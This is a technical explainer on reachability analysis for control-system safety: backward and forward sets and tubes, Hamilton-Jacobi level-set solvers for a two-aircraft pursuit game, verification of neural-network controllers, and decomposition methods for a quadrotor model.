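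A boat that starts 1 metre above the weir must go through that stretch, because even at full power upstream it drifts down at 1 metre per second. But for any instant chosen in advance, the pilot can arrange to be somewhere else. After half a second, a boat at full power upstream is still half a metre above the weir, and after one second, a boat that motored downstream is already 2 metres below it.

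A boat that starts at $x$ is somewhere between $x - 3t$ and $x - t$ after $t$ seconds. This whole range lies in the unsafe stretch only if $x$ is between $3t - 1$ and $t$. That interval is the backward set. It is empty for every $t$ above half a second, so no backward set extends more than half a metre above the weir. The tube runs from −1 to $t$ and grows forever, because the pilot can delay the crossing but can't prevent it.

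The set's definition fixes the time before the input is chosen, so the input can avoid the target at that one moment. In the tube's definition, the time is chosen after the input. Mitchell notes that the same problem affects systems with both a control and a disturbance, which is why Hamilton-Jacobi safety calculations compute the tube.

Mitchell expects forward reachability to be more useful for systems whose dynamics change over time. For such a system, a backward calculation finds the states that fail at a particular time, but safety requirements rarely specify a time. Adding time as a state variable solves this problem but increases the system's dimension.

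### Running time backwards

All of this concerns exact sets. Now suppose a calculation misplaces a state by a small amount $\delta$. After time $t$ the error has become about $\Phi(t)\,\delta$, where the matrix $\Phi$ starts as the identity and follows

$$\dot\Phi = F\,\Phi, \qquad F = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The Jacobian matrix $F$ describes how each state variable's rate of change depends on each state variable. If $F$ is constant, $\Phi(t) = e^{Ft}$, and errors shrink along the directions of eigenvalues with negative real parts and grow along those of eigenvalues with positive real parts.

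A backward calculation follows the dynamics $-f$ instead of $f$, so every eigenvalue changes sign and contraction becomes expansion. Suppose the difference between a cup of tea's temperature and the room's shrinks by a factor of $e$ every ten minutes. After 100 minutes it has shrunk by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Two cups that started 10 degrees apart now differ by less than a thousandth of a degree, so the final temperature is easy to predict. But if we calculate the starting temperature from a final temperature that is off by a thousandth of a degree, the answer is off by 22 degrees.

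The braking car does not have this problem. Both eigenvalues of its Jacobian are zero, and an error of 0.1 m/s in speed becomes an error of half a metre in position after 5 seconds, whether time runs forward or backward.

Mitchell's main example is the toggle circuit, a small group of transistors whose output voltage goes through one cycle for every two cycles of its input. Engineers can chain toggles to make a counter. In 1996 Mark Greenstreet used forward reachability to verify that, under suitable constraints on the input signal, the output has twice the input's period and meets the same constraints. One toggle can therefore safely drive the next.

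Mitchell simulated the circuit with a simple transistor model and computed the eigenvalues of its Jacobian along the way. With time measured in units of ten nanoseconds, the most negative real part is around −1000 or lower. In a forward calculation, the excess in the enclosures therefore becomes negligible almost at once. Mitchell estimates that errors in a backward calculation could grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$ or more within the short simulated time. This is about $10^{434}$, which exceeds the largest double-precision number, about $10^{308}$.

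The figure is an estimate from the linear error equation. Mitchell didn't run a backward computation on the circuit, and the linear equation no longer describes an error once it is large. But such a computation would lose all its accuracy long before errors grew by close to this factor.

Forward propagation is the better choice here because it is both valid and accurate. The circuit has no control to choose, so the question is whether it works for every permitted input signal, and all four worst-case constructions are valid ways to answer that. Of the four, only the forward ones are accurate. If the question had been whether some control could keep the circuit safe, only the backward tube would have been valid, and the engineer would have had to compute it despite the error growth.

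A better algorithm doesn't avoid the problem. If a system's dynamics can run in reverse, a forward program can compute the backward tube from the reversed system, so the two kinds of program are mathematically interchangeable. But the forward program then works on the expanding dynamics. Grid methods don't follow individual trajectories, but Mitchell argues that they have trouble too, because their approximations still depend on how the system evolves. A backward program that computes a forward set reverses time twice and is unlikely to have trouble.

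Backward calculation can also magnify errors in systems whose state jumps. Mitchell analyses a block that rocks from side to side, where each change of side multiplies one of its two state variables by a factor $\rho$. A backward calculation therefore magnifies errors in that variable by $1/\rho$ at each change. With $\rho = 0.8$, this factor is 1.25, which matters only after a great many changes. With $\rho = 0.001$, for a block of soft material that settles after rocking once or twice, it is 1000.

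A control can also shift the block's centre of mass, but only while the block isn't leaning too far. At certain states, the motion just after the shift runs parallel to the boundary of the region where the shift is allowed. Tiny errors there could make a backward tube wrongly include states from before the shift or, more dangerously, leave them out.

### From hundreds against four to the present

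In 2007, Mitchell also compared the sizes of the systems that each approach could handle. Methods whose shapes move with the system had reached hundreds of state variables. Methods on a fixed grid had not gone much beyond four, and his slides include the question "No examples beyond four dimensions?" The two groups of methods solved different problems, however. Most of the theory for moving shapes assumed linear dynamics, and few of those methods allowed an input that shrinks the set. The grid methods worked directly with nonlinear dynamics, and most could handle both inputs that enlarge the set and inputs that shrink it.

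For linear systems, forward propagation has since gone from hundreds of state variables to the billion mentioned earlier, while exponential growth still limits the grids. The more interesting change is that shapes can now move backward with a control and a disturbance in play. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2025), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, give the first such method for linear systems in continuous time, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + Ew$, where $w$ is the disturbance. For a single instant $t$, the unsafe states are

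$$R(t) = e^{-At}\Big(\big(X \oplus -Z_W(t)\big) \ominus Z_U(t)\Big)$$

Here $X$ is the unsafe set, and $Z_W(t)$ and $Z_U(t)$ contain every displacement that the disturbance and the control can produce by time $t$. The set $P \ominus Q$ consists of the points $x$ for which $x + q$ lies in $P$ for every $q$ in $Q$. The formula thus enlarges the unsafe set by $Z_W(t)$, shrinks the result by $Z_U(t)$, and carries it back in time.

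Mitchell's boat gives a quick check. After a quarter of a second, the current has moved the boat 0.5 metres, so the unsafe stretch from −1 to 0 becomes −0.5 to 0.5. The motor can shift the boat by 0.25 metres either way, which leaves −0.25 to 0.25 unsafe, matching the interval from $3t-1$ to $t$. Beyond half a second, the motor's range is wider than the stretch, so nothing is left.

The unsafe tube is harder to compute. For one fixed control schedule, standard forward tools applied to the reversed system can enclose all the states from which the disturbance could cause a failure. A state belongs to the tube only if the disturbance could cause a failure under every schedule, so the tube is the intersection of all these sets. Wetzlinger and Althoff compute one set in full, for a control held at the middle of its range. They then trim that set with two flat cuts per state variable, each derived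 from the schedule that restricts the tube most in that direction. Leaving out the other schedules can only make the result too large, which errs on the side of safety.

For the boat with its motor off, the set over a horizon $T$ runs from −1 to $2T$. Running the motor at full power upstream cuts this set at $T$, which gives exactly Mitchell's tube.

Their definition gives the disturbance slightly more information than the Hamilton-Jacobi one does, because the disturbance may depend on the whole control schedule, including future inputs. This too can only enlarge the tube.

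Wetzlinger and Althoff tested the method on a pursuit game with four state variables, the relative positions and speeds of two players. Their program computed the unsafe tube over a horizon of one time unit in 0.11 seconds. A Hamilton-Jacobi solver gave similar results but took 2.4 seconds with 15 grid points per variable and 197 seconds with 35. The grid also has to cover the whole tube, so the user needs to know roughly where the tube lies beforehand.

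The larger test is a convoy of trucks with three state variables per truck, a horizon of 2 seconds and a limit of 100 seconds for each computation. The unsafe set at one instant took 84 seconds to compute for 2,001 state variables. The unsafe tube took 70 seconds for 99 variables and exceeded the limit at 150. As the boat example showed, the set at one instant doesn't establish safety, so the 99-variable result is the relevant one for collision avoidance. The paper's headline claim of "well over a hundred state variables" holds for the instantaneous sets and for tubes of states that can surely reach a goal, which took 22 seconds for 300 variables.

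For the unsafe tube, the amount of computation grows as the number of variables to the power 4.5 if the number of time steps stays fixed. The method applies only to linear systems over a finite horizon, and some error remains however short the steps are. It also contains the factor $e^{-At}$. This factor is Mitchell's time reversal, and for a strongly contracting system it magnifies any error already in the shapes.

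### Loops with neural controllers

When a trained neural network supplies the control, the policy is fixed and the question is again whether the system can fail under it. Forward and backward reachability are therefore both valid in principle, and the choice depends on which gives tighter sets.

Working backward through a neural network is awkward because its layers often can't be inverted. The common ReLU function outputs zero for every negative input, so a zero output could have come from infinitely many inputs, and the matrices between layers often have no inverse. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid inverting the network. They first ignore it and find a box containing every state from which some permitted control could take the system into the unsafe set in one step. Next they run an ordinary forward tool on that box to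 get upper and lower bounds on the network's output. Finally, they find the smallest and largest values of each state variable for which a control within those bounds could still lead into the unsafe set. The resulting box becomes the target for the step before.

In the main example, a robot drives past an obstacle, starting from a square directly in front of it. The network steers around one side from some starting points and around the other side from the rest. A forward tool used a single convex shape per step, which had to cover both routes and the obstacle between them, so it couldn't prove safety. It ran for 0.5 seconds. The backward calculation took 2.0 seconds, and its boxes stayed close to the obstacle, which proved that the robot was safe. Splitting the starting square would also have let the forward method prove safety, but only with a cut exactly along the line where the network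 switches from one side to the other.

Backward sets also revealed a flaw in a second version of the robot, whose network chose a speed and a heading. On the far side of the obstacle, the boxes moved steadily away from it. Rober and colleagues traced this to the heading angle, which ran from 0 to $2\pi$. Behind the obstacle, the network had learned angles near 0 just above the axis and angles near $2\pi$ just below it, which are almost the same direction. Because the network's output is continuous, somewhere in between it commands $\pi$, which sends the robot straight back into the obstacle. The robot started on the other side, so the proof still held. If the angles had run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, the flaw would have been in the robot's path.

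The backward boxes loosen with each step, just as forward enclosures do. In a test with two state variables, boxing the set at every step produced a final box about 25 times as large as the tightest possible one. Keeping the constraints from every step and boxing only the last set reduced this to between 4 and 6 times. Splitting the boxes also helps. For a linear model of a quadrotor with six state variables, an even split needed 15,625 pieces and 3,796 seconds. Splitting only where it mattered, together with faster linear programming, reduced the time to 28 seconds. In that case the box for one step back lay entirely inside the unsafe set, so no state outside the unsafe set could ever enter it. However, the model includes the quadrotor's position only once per second, so the proof does not rule out a collision between those times.

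Work published in 2026 still faces the same trade-off. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which is about forward verification, contrasts loose step-by-step sets with tighter ones that track how variables depend on each other across time. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable algorithm yet solves the backward equation for neural feedback systems directly. The paper instead computes a box that is certainly too large, then searches for the largest part of it that a forward calculation can prove will land in the target.

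*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes states that may reach a target from states that must. To prove that a system avoids an obstacle, one over-approximates the "may" states, as usual, but a proof that it reaches a goal needs a set that contains only "must" states. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes reachable sets in both directions for controllers with memory, using hybrid zonotopes. These are zonotopes in which some generators can only be fully added or fully subtracted, so a single hybrid zonotope can describe several separate pieces, such as two routes around an obstacle.

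These neural-network methods all analyse only the control that the network supplies. If they find a possible collision, a different controller might still avoid it, as with the braking car under a fixed policy.

### Which question calls for which method

| Question | Suitable calculation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is a system with a fixed controller safe under every disturbance? | Any worst-case construction; forward if the system contracts strongly | Forward shapes can loosen; backward errors grow under contraction |
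| Does a given neural controller avoid an obstacle when its trajectories split around it? | Backward sets for that controller, or forward sets that can represent separate pieces | Boxes loosen at each step, and splitting them is costly |
| Can some control keep a nonlinear system safe, whatever the disturbance does? | Backward tube from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation | The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
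| Can some control keep a large linear system safe over a fixed horizon? | Backward tube by propagating shapes | The tube is somewhat too large, and about 100 variables was the limit in the 2025 test |
| From which states can the control surely reach a goal? | Backward tube with the control working towards the target | An approximation must be too small rather than too large |
| Is a system safe if its dynamics change with the clock? | Forward propagation, or a backward tube with time as an extra state variable | The extra variable adds a dimension |

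## Two aircraft on a collision course: solving the equation on a grid

For the car and the wall, full braking was clearly the best response, so one trajectory gave the whole value function. When two aircraft can both turn, the best turn for each depends on what the other does, so engineers solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality numerically on a grid of states. In the standard test problem, two aircraft fly at the same altitude. The evader tries to keep its distance, and the pursuer, modeled as the disturbance, may turn in whatever way brings the two closest.

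In his book *Differential Games* (1967), Isaacs worked out the regions from which a pursuer can force a capture. Merz solved the pursuit game analytically for two identical vehicles in 1972, so engineers can check a program's output against a known answer.

### Three state variables and a closed-form Hamiltonian

Each aircraft has a position in the plane and a heading, which makes six numbers. Only the relative position and heading matter for a collision, so three are enough. Place the evader at the origin, facing along the first axis. Then $x_1$ is how far ahead the pursuer is, $x_2$ is how far it is to the left, and $\psi$ is its heading relative to the evader's. The control $u$ is the evader's turn rate and the disturbance $d$ is the pursuer's, with left turns positive. Mitchell (2008), in *Eulerian Approaches to Backward Reachability*, gives both aircraft a speed of 5 and turn rates between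 −1 and 1, and counts any distance of 5 or less as a collision. The state then changes at the rates

$$\dot x_1 = -5 + 5\cos\psi + u\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = 5\sin\psi - u\,x_1, \qquad \dot\psi = d - u$$

The −5 comes from the evader's forward motion, and the cosine and sine terms come from the pursuer's. The terms with $u$ appear because the axes turn with the evader. When the evader turns left, an aircraft straight ahead shifts to the evader's right.

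The unsafe set is a cylinder, because a collision can happen at any relative heading:

$$l(x) = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} - 5$$

Write $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_\psi$ for the slopes of the value function in the three variables. In $\nabla V \cdot f$, the control multiplies $V_1x_2 - V_2x_1 - V_\psi$ and the disturbance multiplies $V_\psi$. The best control adds the size of the first quantity and the worst disturbance subtracts the size of the second, so

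$$H = 5\big[V_1(\cos\psi - 1) + V_2\sin\psi\big] + |V_1x_2 - V_2x_1 - V_\psi| - |V_\psi|$$

The tube contains every head-on start within 15 units, although the collision zone has a radius of only 5. To see why, suppose the aircraft fly straight at each other and the pursuer mirrors each of the evader's turns. Once the evader has turned by an angle $\theta$, the gap closes at a rate of $10\cos\theta$, so even if the evader turns as hard as it can, the gap shrinks by 10 units before the two fly side by side. The tube may reach further, since the pursuer may have a better strategy than mirroring.

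### Creases, and the solutions that survive them

The value function of this game can't be smooth. Swapping left and right turns the state $(x_1, x_2, \psi)$ into $(x_1, -x_2, -\psi)$ and leaves the value unchanged. A head-on approach, with $x_2 = 0$ and $\psi = \pi$, is its own mirror image. If $V$ had a gradient all along this line, symmetry would force $V_2$ and $V_\psi$ to be zero there, and the Hamiltonian would reduce to $-10V_1$. The equation would then describe two aircraft that fly straight at each other without turning and collide, however far apart they started. But a distant evader can escape by turning left or right, so $V$ has a crease there, as it does for a car steering around a post.

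A smaller example makes the difficulty easier to calculate. A balloon without a motor drifts in a corridor with walls at $z = -1$ and $z = 1$ metre, and draughts push it either way at up to 1 metre per second. Take $l = 1 - z^2$, which is perfectly smooth and reaches zero at both walls. The worst draught carries the balloon towards the nearer wall, so with time $\tau$ left the value is

$$V = 1 - (|z| + \tau)^2$$

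Along the middle of the corridor, the slope in $z$, $V_z$, jumps from $2\tau$ to $-2\tau$. The Hamiltonian here is $-|V_z|$, which is undefined at the jump because $V_z$ doesn't exist there. The equation therefore has no ordinary solution, meaning one with a gradient everywhere.

If the equation has to hold only where the function has a gradient, it admits false solutions. For example, if there are no walls and $l = 1$ everywhere, the balloon has nothing to hit, so the true value is 1. But the function $W = \min\{1,\; 1 + |z| - \tau\}$ also satisfies the equation wherever it has a gradient. Where $W$ is below 1, it increases at rate 1 as time passes and has a slope of ±1, so the two terms cancel. With 2 seconds left, $W$ is −1 at $z = 0$, which would wrongly mean that the balloon cannot avoid a crash.

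In the early 1980s, Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions developed the theory that excludes such functions. Their viscosity solutions must pass a test at every point, including the creases. The test applies to every smooth function $\varphi$ that touches $V$ at the point. When the slopes of $\varphi$ replace those of $V$ in the left-hand side of the variational inequality, the result must be zero or positive if $\varphi$ touches from above, and zero or negative if it touches from below.

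The false solution $W$ has a valley at $z = 0$, where the flat function $\varphi = 1 - \tau$ touches it from below. This function increases at rate 1 in $t$ and has zero slope in $z$, so $D_t\varphi + H = 1$. Since $l - W = \tau$ is also positive, the smaller of the two quantities is positive, and $W$ fails the test from below. The true solution $V$ for the corridor has a ridge at $z = 0$, which no smooth function can touch from below. A smooth function that touches the ridge from above has a slope between $-2\tau$ and $2\tau$, so $D_t\varphi + H = 2\tau - |\varphi_z| \ge 0$. Since $l - V = \tau^2$ is positive, the smaller of the two quantities is nonnegative, and $V$ passes.

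The name "viscosity solution" comes from an older way of selecting the same solution, which adds a small viscosity term to the equation to smooth out the kinks and then shrinks that term to zero. Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis proved in 1984 that the value function of a differential game is the viscosity solution of its Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. However, their theorem concerned games scored only on the final state, which give the reachable set for a single instant rather than the reachable tube for the whole time interval.

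Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, closed this gap by giving the pursuer one more input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the dynamics. Setting it to zero freezes the game at the moment of collision. The resulting equation is

$$D_tV + \min\{0, H\} = 0$$

This describes the same tube as the form with $l - V$. Kirchner, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions*, write it with time reversed, so the minimum becomes a maximum, and explain that this keeps the level sets from contracting. One earlier formulation could make the solution discontinuous, which ruins numerical accuracy. Another applied the minimum only after the computation had finished and was unsound for some problems with non-convex sets.

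### The level-set algorithm

Stanley Osher and James Sethian published the level-set method in 1988 as a way to track moving fronts, such as the edge of a flame. The method stores a function on a fixed grid, rather than the front itself, and treats the front as the place where the function is zero. The front can then split, merge or grow corners without special treatment. For the aircraft, the front is the edge of the backward reachable tube.

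The computation starts with a box of states large enough to contain the whole tube. Suppose it covers −20 to 20 in both position variables and all headings, with 101 grid points per axis. The points are 0.4 apart in position and about 0.06 radians apart in heading. The heading axis wraps around, so its last point is next to its first. At each point the program stores $V = l$, the value when no time is left. It then works backwards in small time steps.

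At each step, the program first estimates the slope along every axis using two differences, $p^-$ towards the previous grid point and $p^+$ towards the next. The two nearly agree except across a crease. Averaging them is the simplest way to combine them, but it can fail badly. In the balloon's corridor, with points 0.1 metres apart, the middle point has the value 1 and its neighbours 0.99. The average slope there is zero, so the Hamiltonian is zero and the value stays at 1. By symmetry, this happens at every step. The program would therefore classify the middle of the corridor as safe for ever, even though a draught can carry the balloon from there to a wall in one second.

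The standard cure, the Lax-Friedrichs scheme, adds a term that depends on how much the two slopes disagree:

$$\hat H = H\Big(\frac{p^- + p^+}{2}\Big) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{p_i^+ - p_i^-}{2}$$

The number $\alpha_i$ must be at least the highest speed at which the state can move along axis $i$. For the balloon it is 1. The slopes at the middle point are $p^- = 0.1$ and $p^+ = -0.1$, so the added term is −0.1. A time step of 0.1 seconds lowers the value from 1 to 0.99, and after ten steps the value is 0. Both values are exact because the balloon crosses one cell per step. With shorter steps, the term lowers the middle value slightly too much.

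This term is called numerical dissipation, and it acts like the friction that gave viscosity solutions their name. It lowers the value on ridges, which is a cautious error, but it also raises the value in valleys, which can shrink a narrow part of the tube and wrongly classify the lost states as safe.

The time step also has a limit. During one step, nothing may travel further than the neighbouring grid points whose values the program uses, which requires

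$$\Delta t \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\Delta x_i} \le 1$$

For the aircraft, $\alpha_1 = 5(1 - \cos\psi) + |x_2|$, $\alpha_2 = 5|\sin\psi| + |x_1|$ and $\alpha_\psi = 2$. The time step is most restricted at the corners of the box, because when the evader turns, a distant aircraft moves quickly relative to it. With the grid above, the time step limit is about 0.006 time units, so a horizon of 3 takes about 490 steps. Halving the spacing gives eight times as many points and halves the time step, so the work grows sixteenfold.

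The program then updates every point and takes the minimum with $l$:

$$V_{\text{new}} = \min\{\,l,\;\; V + \Delta t\,\hat H\,\}$$

Mitchell and colleagues apply the equivalent minimum of zero and $H$ instead. They also use more accurate methods for the slopes and time steps. They estimate slopes with a fifth-order scheme that combines several overlapping groups of neighbouring points and gives little weight to any group that straddles a crease. Each time step averages two or three trial steps. At the edge of the box, where a point has no outer neighbour, they extrapolate the values in a straight line away from zero so that the edge doesn't create a false front.

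The computation stops when the largest change at any grid point falls below a chosen tolerance. If this happens before the tube touches the edge of the box, the tube has converged, up to numerical error. The program finds the edge of the tube by interpolating between neighbouring grid points whose values have opposite signs, which locates it more finely than the grid spacing.

The same table of values gives the safe control. The evader should turn left if $V_1x_2 - V_2x_1 - V_\psi$ is positive and right if it is negative. Where $V = l$, with the pursuer already at its closest and moving away, this quantity is zero because turning doesn't immediately change the distance. An aircraft needs only the final table, about 8 megabytes, and a formula for interpolating between its entries.

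Mitchell distributes a Matlab toolbox whose manual, *toolboxLS 1.1*, includes the two-aircraft game among its examples. Bansal and colleagues describe two programs that build on it. HelperOC, also in Matlab, adds ready-made vehicle models, and BEACLS reproduces the functions of the toolbox and helperOC in C++ for graphics processors. In the 2017 version of helperOC, the user had to derive the best control and the worst disturbance by hand for each new vehicle, as in the Hamiltonian above. One setting determines whether helperOC computes a set or a tube. *LevelSetPy* (Molu, 2025) presents a newer package for graphics processors that uses the same Lax-Friedrichs scheme.

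### How accurate it is

Merz's solution places the pursuer at the origin, but the tube has a different shape when the evader is there, so Mitchell (2001), in *Games of Two Identical Vehicles*, adapted the solution before comparing the program with it. Mitchell and colleagues then measured the error of the computed tube at about 240,000 points on the true surface. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was below 3 percent of a cell. The average error also fell faster than the grid spacing as they refined the grid. They report similar or better accuracy on other problems in two and three dimensions. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, chose such problems for their sharp features.

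These are strong results for a problem with creases, but few games have an analytic solution to check against. *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with Analytic Solution* (Mitchell, 2020) proposes another such benchmark, for tubes in which one player steers towards a target while the other interferes.

Mitchell and colleagues also tried the method on real air traffic, where controllers must keep aircraft five nautical miles apart. They took speeds and turning limits from recorded flight data and computed tubes in advance for a range of these values. For each pair of aircraft, they solved the game twice, with each aircraft as the evader once, and flagged a conflict whenever one aircraft was inside the other's tube. In one case, a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the tube of a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco, and the records show that the controller resolved the conflict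 by telling the Philadelphia flight to descend.

In about 1,600 examples from the Oakland control centre, the method reportedly caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Mitchell's 2008 slides list 25 conflicts and two false alarms among 1,590 pairs. That is too few conflicts to rule out occasional misses. A method that missed one conflict in twenty would still catch all 25 about 28 percent of the time.

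### What each extra variable costs

The three-variable game is easy to solve on a current computer, though it took Mitchell 20 minutes in 2008. Models with more variables are harder because each added variable multiplies the number of grid points by 101. The table assumes 8 bytes per value and a computer that updates a billion points per second.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory | Time for one step |
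|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 million | 8 megabytes | 1 millisecond |
| 4 | 104 million | 830 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 84 gigabytes | 11 seconds |
| 6 | 1.06 × 10¹² | 8.5 terabytes | 18 minutes |
| 9 | 1.09 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 million terabytes | 35 years |

A computation needs hundreds of steps. At 500 steps, the six-variable problem would take about six days, if a computer could hold it in memory. The nine-variable problem would take over 17,000 years. This exponential growth with the number of variables is called the curse of dimensionality.

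In a university tutorial, Kuwajerwala and Chen report that one newer tool with a Python interface, running without a graphics processor, was over 100 times faster than helperOC. With 101 grid points per axis, a hundredfold speedup offsets the added computation of only about one more state variable.

A coarser grid helps more but is less accurate. With 21 points per axis, a six-variable problem has only 86 million points and fits in 700 megabytes. But in a box 40 units wide, the points would be 2 units apart, so an error of one cell would be 40 percent of the collision radius in the aircraft game. Narrow parts of the tube could also disappear between grid points.

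In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues described grid computation as interactive for systems with up to three variables and "slow but feasible" for four or five. Kirchner and colleagues wrote in 2020 that grids have limited use for vehicle models with more than four variables. Examples from 2025 fall in the same range. The grid solver that Wetzlinger and Althoff used for comparison in their pursuit game handled four variables with 35 grid points per variable, and another grid computation that year ran out of memory with five variables.

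### Why a converging method gives no bound

Level-set programs are designed to give the most accurate answer, and Mitchell and colleagues state that the error "may be of either sign", so a program can label an unsafe state as safe. Convergence theorems don't rule this out at a fixed grid spacing. Crandall and Lions proved in 1984 that monotone schemes, in which raising any stored value never lowers an updated one, converge to the viscosity solution with an error that shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the time step. A safety margin for a particular grid also requires the constant in front of that rate, which the usual solvers don't compute. Moreover, the basic Lax-Friedrichs scheme is monotone when the time step stays within its limit, but the version with fifth-order slopes is not. Confidence in the more accurate program therefore rests on tests such as the comparison with Merz's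 solution.

An engineer could enlarge the computed tube by one cell, since that was roughly the largest error in the two-aircraft test. This is a sensible precaution, but no theorem guarantees that the error will be as small in other problems.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), Tabbara, Badr and Sibai propose a sound alternative for discrete-time systems. They compute lower and upper bounds on the value function that hold for every state in a cell, including those between grid points.

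The algorithm divides the region into cells and treats everything outside as a single extra cell that counts as failure. For each cell $s$, it evaluates $l$ at the centre. It then subtracts the most that $l$ could fall within the cell to get $\underline{l}(s)$, and adds the most that it could rise to get $\overline{l}(s)$. Next, for every cell and every control, it simulates one step from the centre and draws a box around the result that is large enough to contain the outcome from every other state in the cell. All the cells that this box touches are possible successors $s'$. The two bounds then follow from repeating

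$$\underline{V}(s) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\underline{l}(s),\; \max_u \min_{s'} \underline{V}(s')\Big\}, \qquad \overline{V}(s) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\overline{l}(s),\; \max_u \max_{s'} \overline{V}(s')\Big\}$$

This is the recursion from the braking car, except that the successor is uncertain, so the program computes one value assuming the worst possible successor and another assuming the best. After convergence, every state in the cell is safe if $\underline{V}(s)$ is positive and unsafe if $\overline{V}(s)$ is zero or negative. The program splits each unclassified cell in two along its longest side and repeats the calculation. It can count any cells still unclassified at the end as unsafe.

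The box around the simulated step is a forward enclosure, so the method combines both approaches to reachability. Because these one-step boxes are loose, some cells remain unclassified. Each value is one of finitely many $\underline{l}$ and $\overline{l}$ values, so the calculation converges after finitely many iterations and covers an unlimited horizon. The method doesn't use the discounting described for the car, because a lower bound on the discounted value could never be positive.

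Tabbara and colleagues tested the avoidance version on a car that moves at a constant speed of 1, steers around a round obstacle with a radius of 1.3 and has three possible turn rates. They used 120 cells per axis, about 1.7 million in total. The program proved 973,616 cells safe and 464,032 unsafe, and left about 17 percent unclassified. From one random state in each safe cell, they simulated 1,000 steps under the computed control, and every run kept at least the margin given by the lower bound. They simulated every sequence of controls from the corners and one interior state of each unsafe cell, and every run failed within the predicted time.

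The comparison with Mitchell's toolbox used a related task, in which the car must reach a target without hitting the obstacle. With the same cell size, the new algorithm took under 3 seconds and the toolbox 8,046 seconds. However, the two programs solve different problems, because the toolbox works in continuous time and the new algorithm checks the car only every 0.3 seconds. Between checks, a car driving straight could cut about 0.009 units into the obstacle undetected.

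The guarantee has further limits. The theory allows a control but no disturbance, so it doesn't cover the full two-aircraft game. Tabbara and colleagues instead tested a version in which the pursuer flies straight at a constant speed. Everything outside the grid counts as failure, so an evader that gets far enough away also fails. The upper bound is valid only if the control has finitely many options and the program tries all of them, although Tabbara and colleagues describe an extension for continuous controls. The lower bound, which proves safety, is valid even if the program tries only some of the options. The program calculates each step with ordinary numerical integration. A fully rigorous proof would have to bound the error from that too, as some existing solvers can.

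Tabbara and colleagues also dispute Mitchell's claim that viability kernels come with an over-approximation guarantee. In his 2008 slides, Mitchell explains that the computed kernel, slightly enlarged, contains the true one. But for collision avoidance the kernel is the safe set, so a computed kernel that is too large contains unsafe states. Tabbara and colleagues cite the same 1999 work as Mitchell and say that at a fixed resolution the computed kernel can err in either direction and may classify unsafe states as safe.

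Even with sound bounds, memory and computing time limit the grid method. The program has to store the successors of every cell as well as its values, although splitting only the unclassified cells saves some memory. On a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory, it classified 88 percent of the state space for the simplified aircraft game in about 22 minutes, and 94 percent for a four-variable vehicle in about 32 minutes. For a five-variable model of a bicycle, it had classified only 11.5 percent after eight rounds of splitting, and it ran out of memory in the ninth.

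## A quadrotor split into smaller problems: exact and approximate shortcuts

A common model of a quadrotor flying close to hover has ten state variables, so a grid with 101 points per variable would need about $10^{20}$ points. But the model's equations separate into groups that are each small enough for a grid, which let Chen, Herbert and colleagues compute its backward reachable sets with grid software in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016).

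Four of the variables describe motion along one horizontal axis: position $p_x$, velocity $v_x$, tilt $\theta_x$ and tilt rate $\omega_x$.

$$\dot p_x = v_x + d_x, \quad \dot v_x = g\tan\theta_x, \quad \dot\theta_x = -8\theta_x + \omega_x, \quad \dot\omega_x = -10\theta_x + 10S_x$$

The control $S_x$ is the tilt the pilot asks for, at most 10 degrees either way, and the disturbance $d_x$ is wind of up to 0.5 m/s. The other horizontal axis has four equations of the same form with its own tilt command and wind. Vertical motion adds two variables, height and climb rate, and is controlled by thrust.

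The groups share no variables, controls or disturbances. The largest grid therefore has four variables and 104 million points, and one table can serve both horizontal axes. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, had already shown how to rebuild the full solution exactly when a system separates this completely and its dynamics don't change with time.

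### Recombining the pieces

Few systems separate so cleanly, but the groups of variables can overlap. A group is a self-contained subsystem if its variables' rates of change depend only on variables in the group and on the inputs. For a car at constant speed, east position and heading form one such subsystem, and north position and heading form another. They share the heading and the steering control. A six-variable model of a quadrotor doing backflips splits into two subsystems of four variables each, which share the tilt, the tilt rate and both rotor thrusts.

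Whether the small results can be recombined safely depends on the shape of the unsafe set and on what the groups share:

| Unsafe set | Results combined | No shared inputs | Shared control | Shared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A box: unsafe only if both groups are in their unsafe ranges | Sets for one instant | exact | exact | cautious |
| A box | Tubes | cautious | cautious | cautious |
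| Two walls: unsafe if either group is in its unsafe range | Tubes | exact | can miss unsafe states | cautious at worst |

Let $l_1$ and $l_2$ measure each group's distance from its unsafe range. For a box, $l = \max\{l_1, l_2\}$, because a vehicle that is clear of the box in one direction is clear of it altogether. For one instant and no disturbance, the value is

$$V = \max_u \max\{l_1, l_2\} = \max\{V_1, V_2\}$$

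Swapping the order of two maxima doesn't change the value, so the result is exact even if the groups share a control. The vehicle uses the safe control of whichever group has the larger value. If the groups share a disturbance, the result may not be exact, because each small calculation assumes the worst gust for its own group, and a single gust may not be the worst for both.

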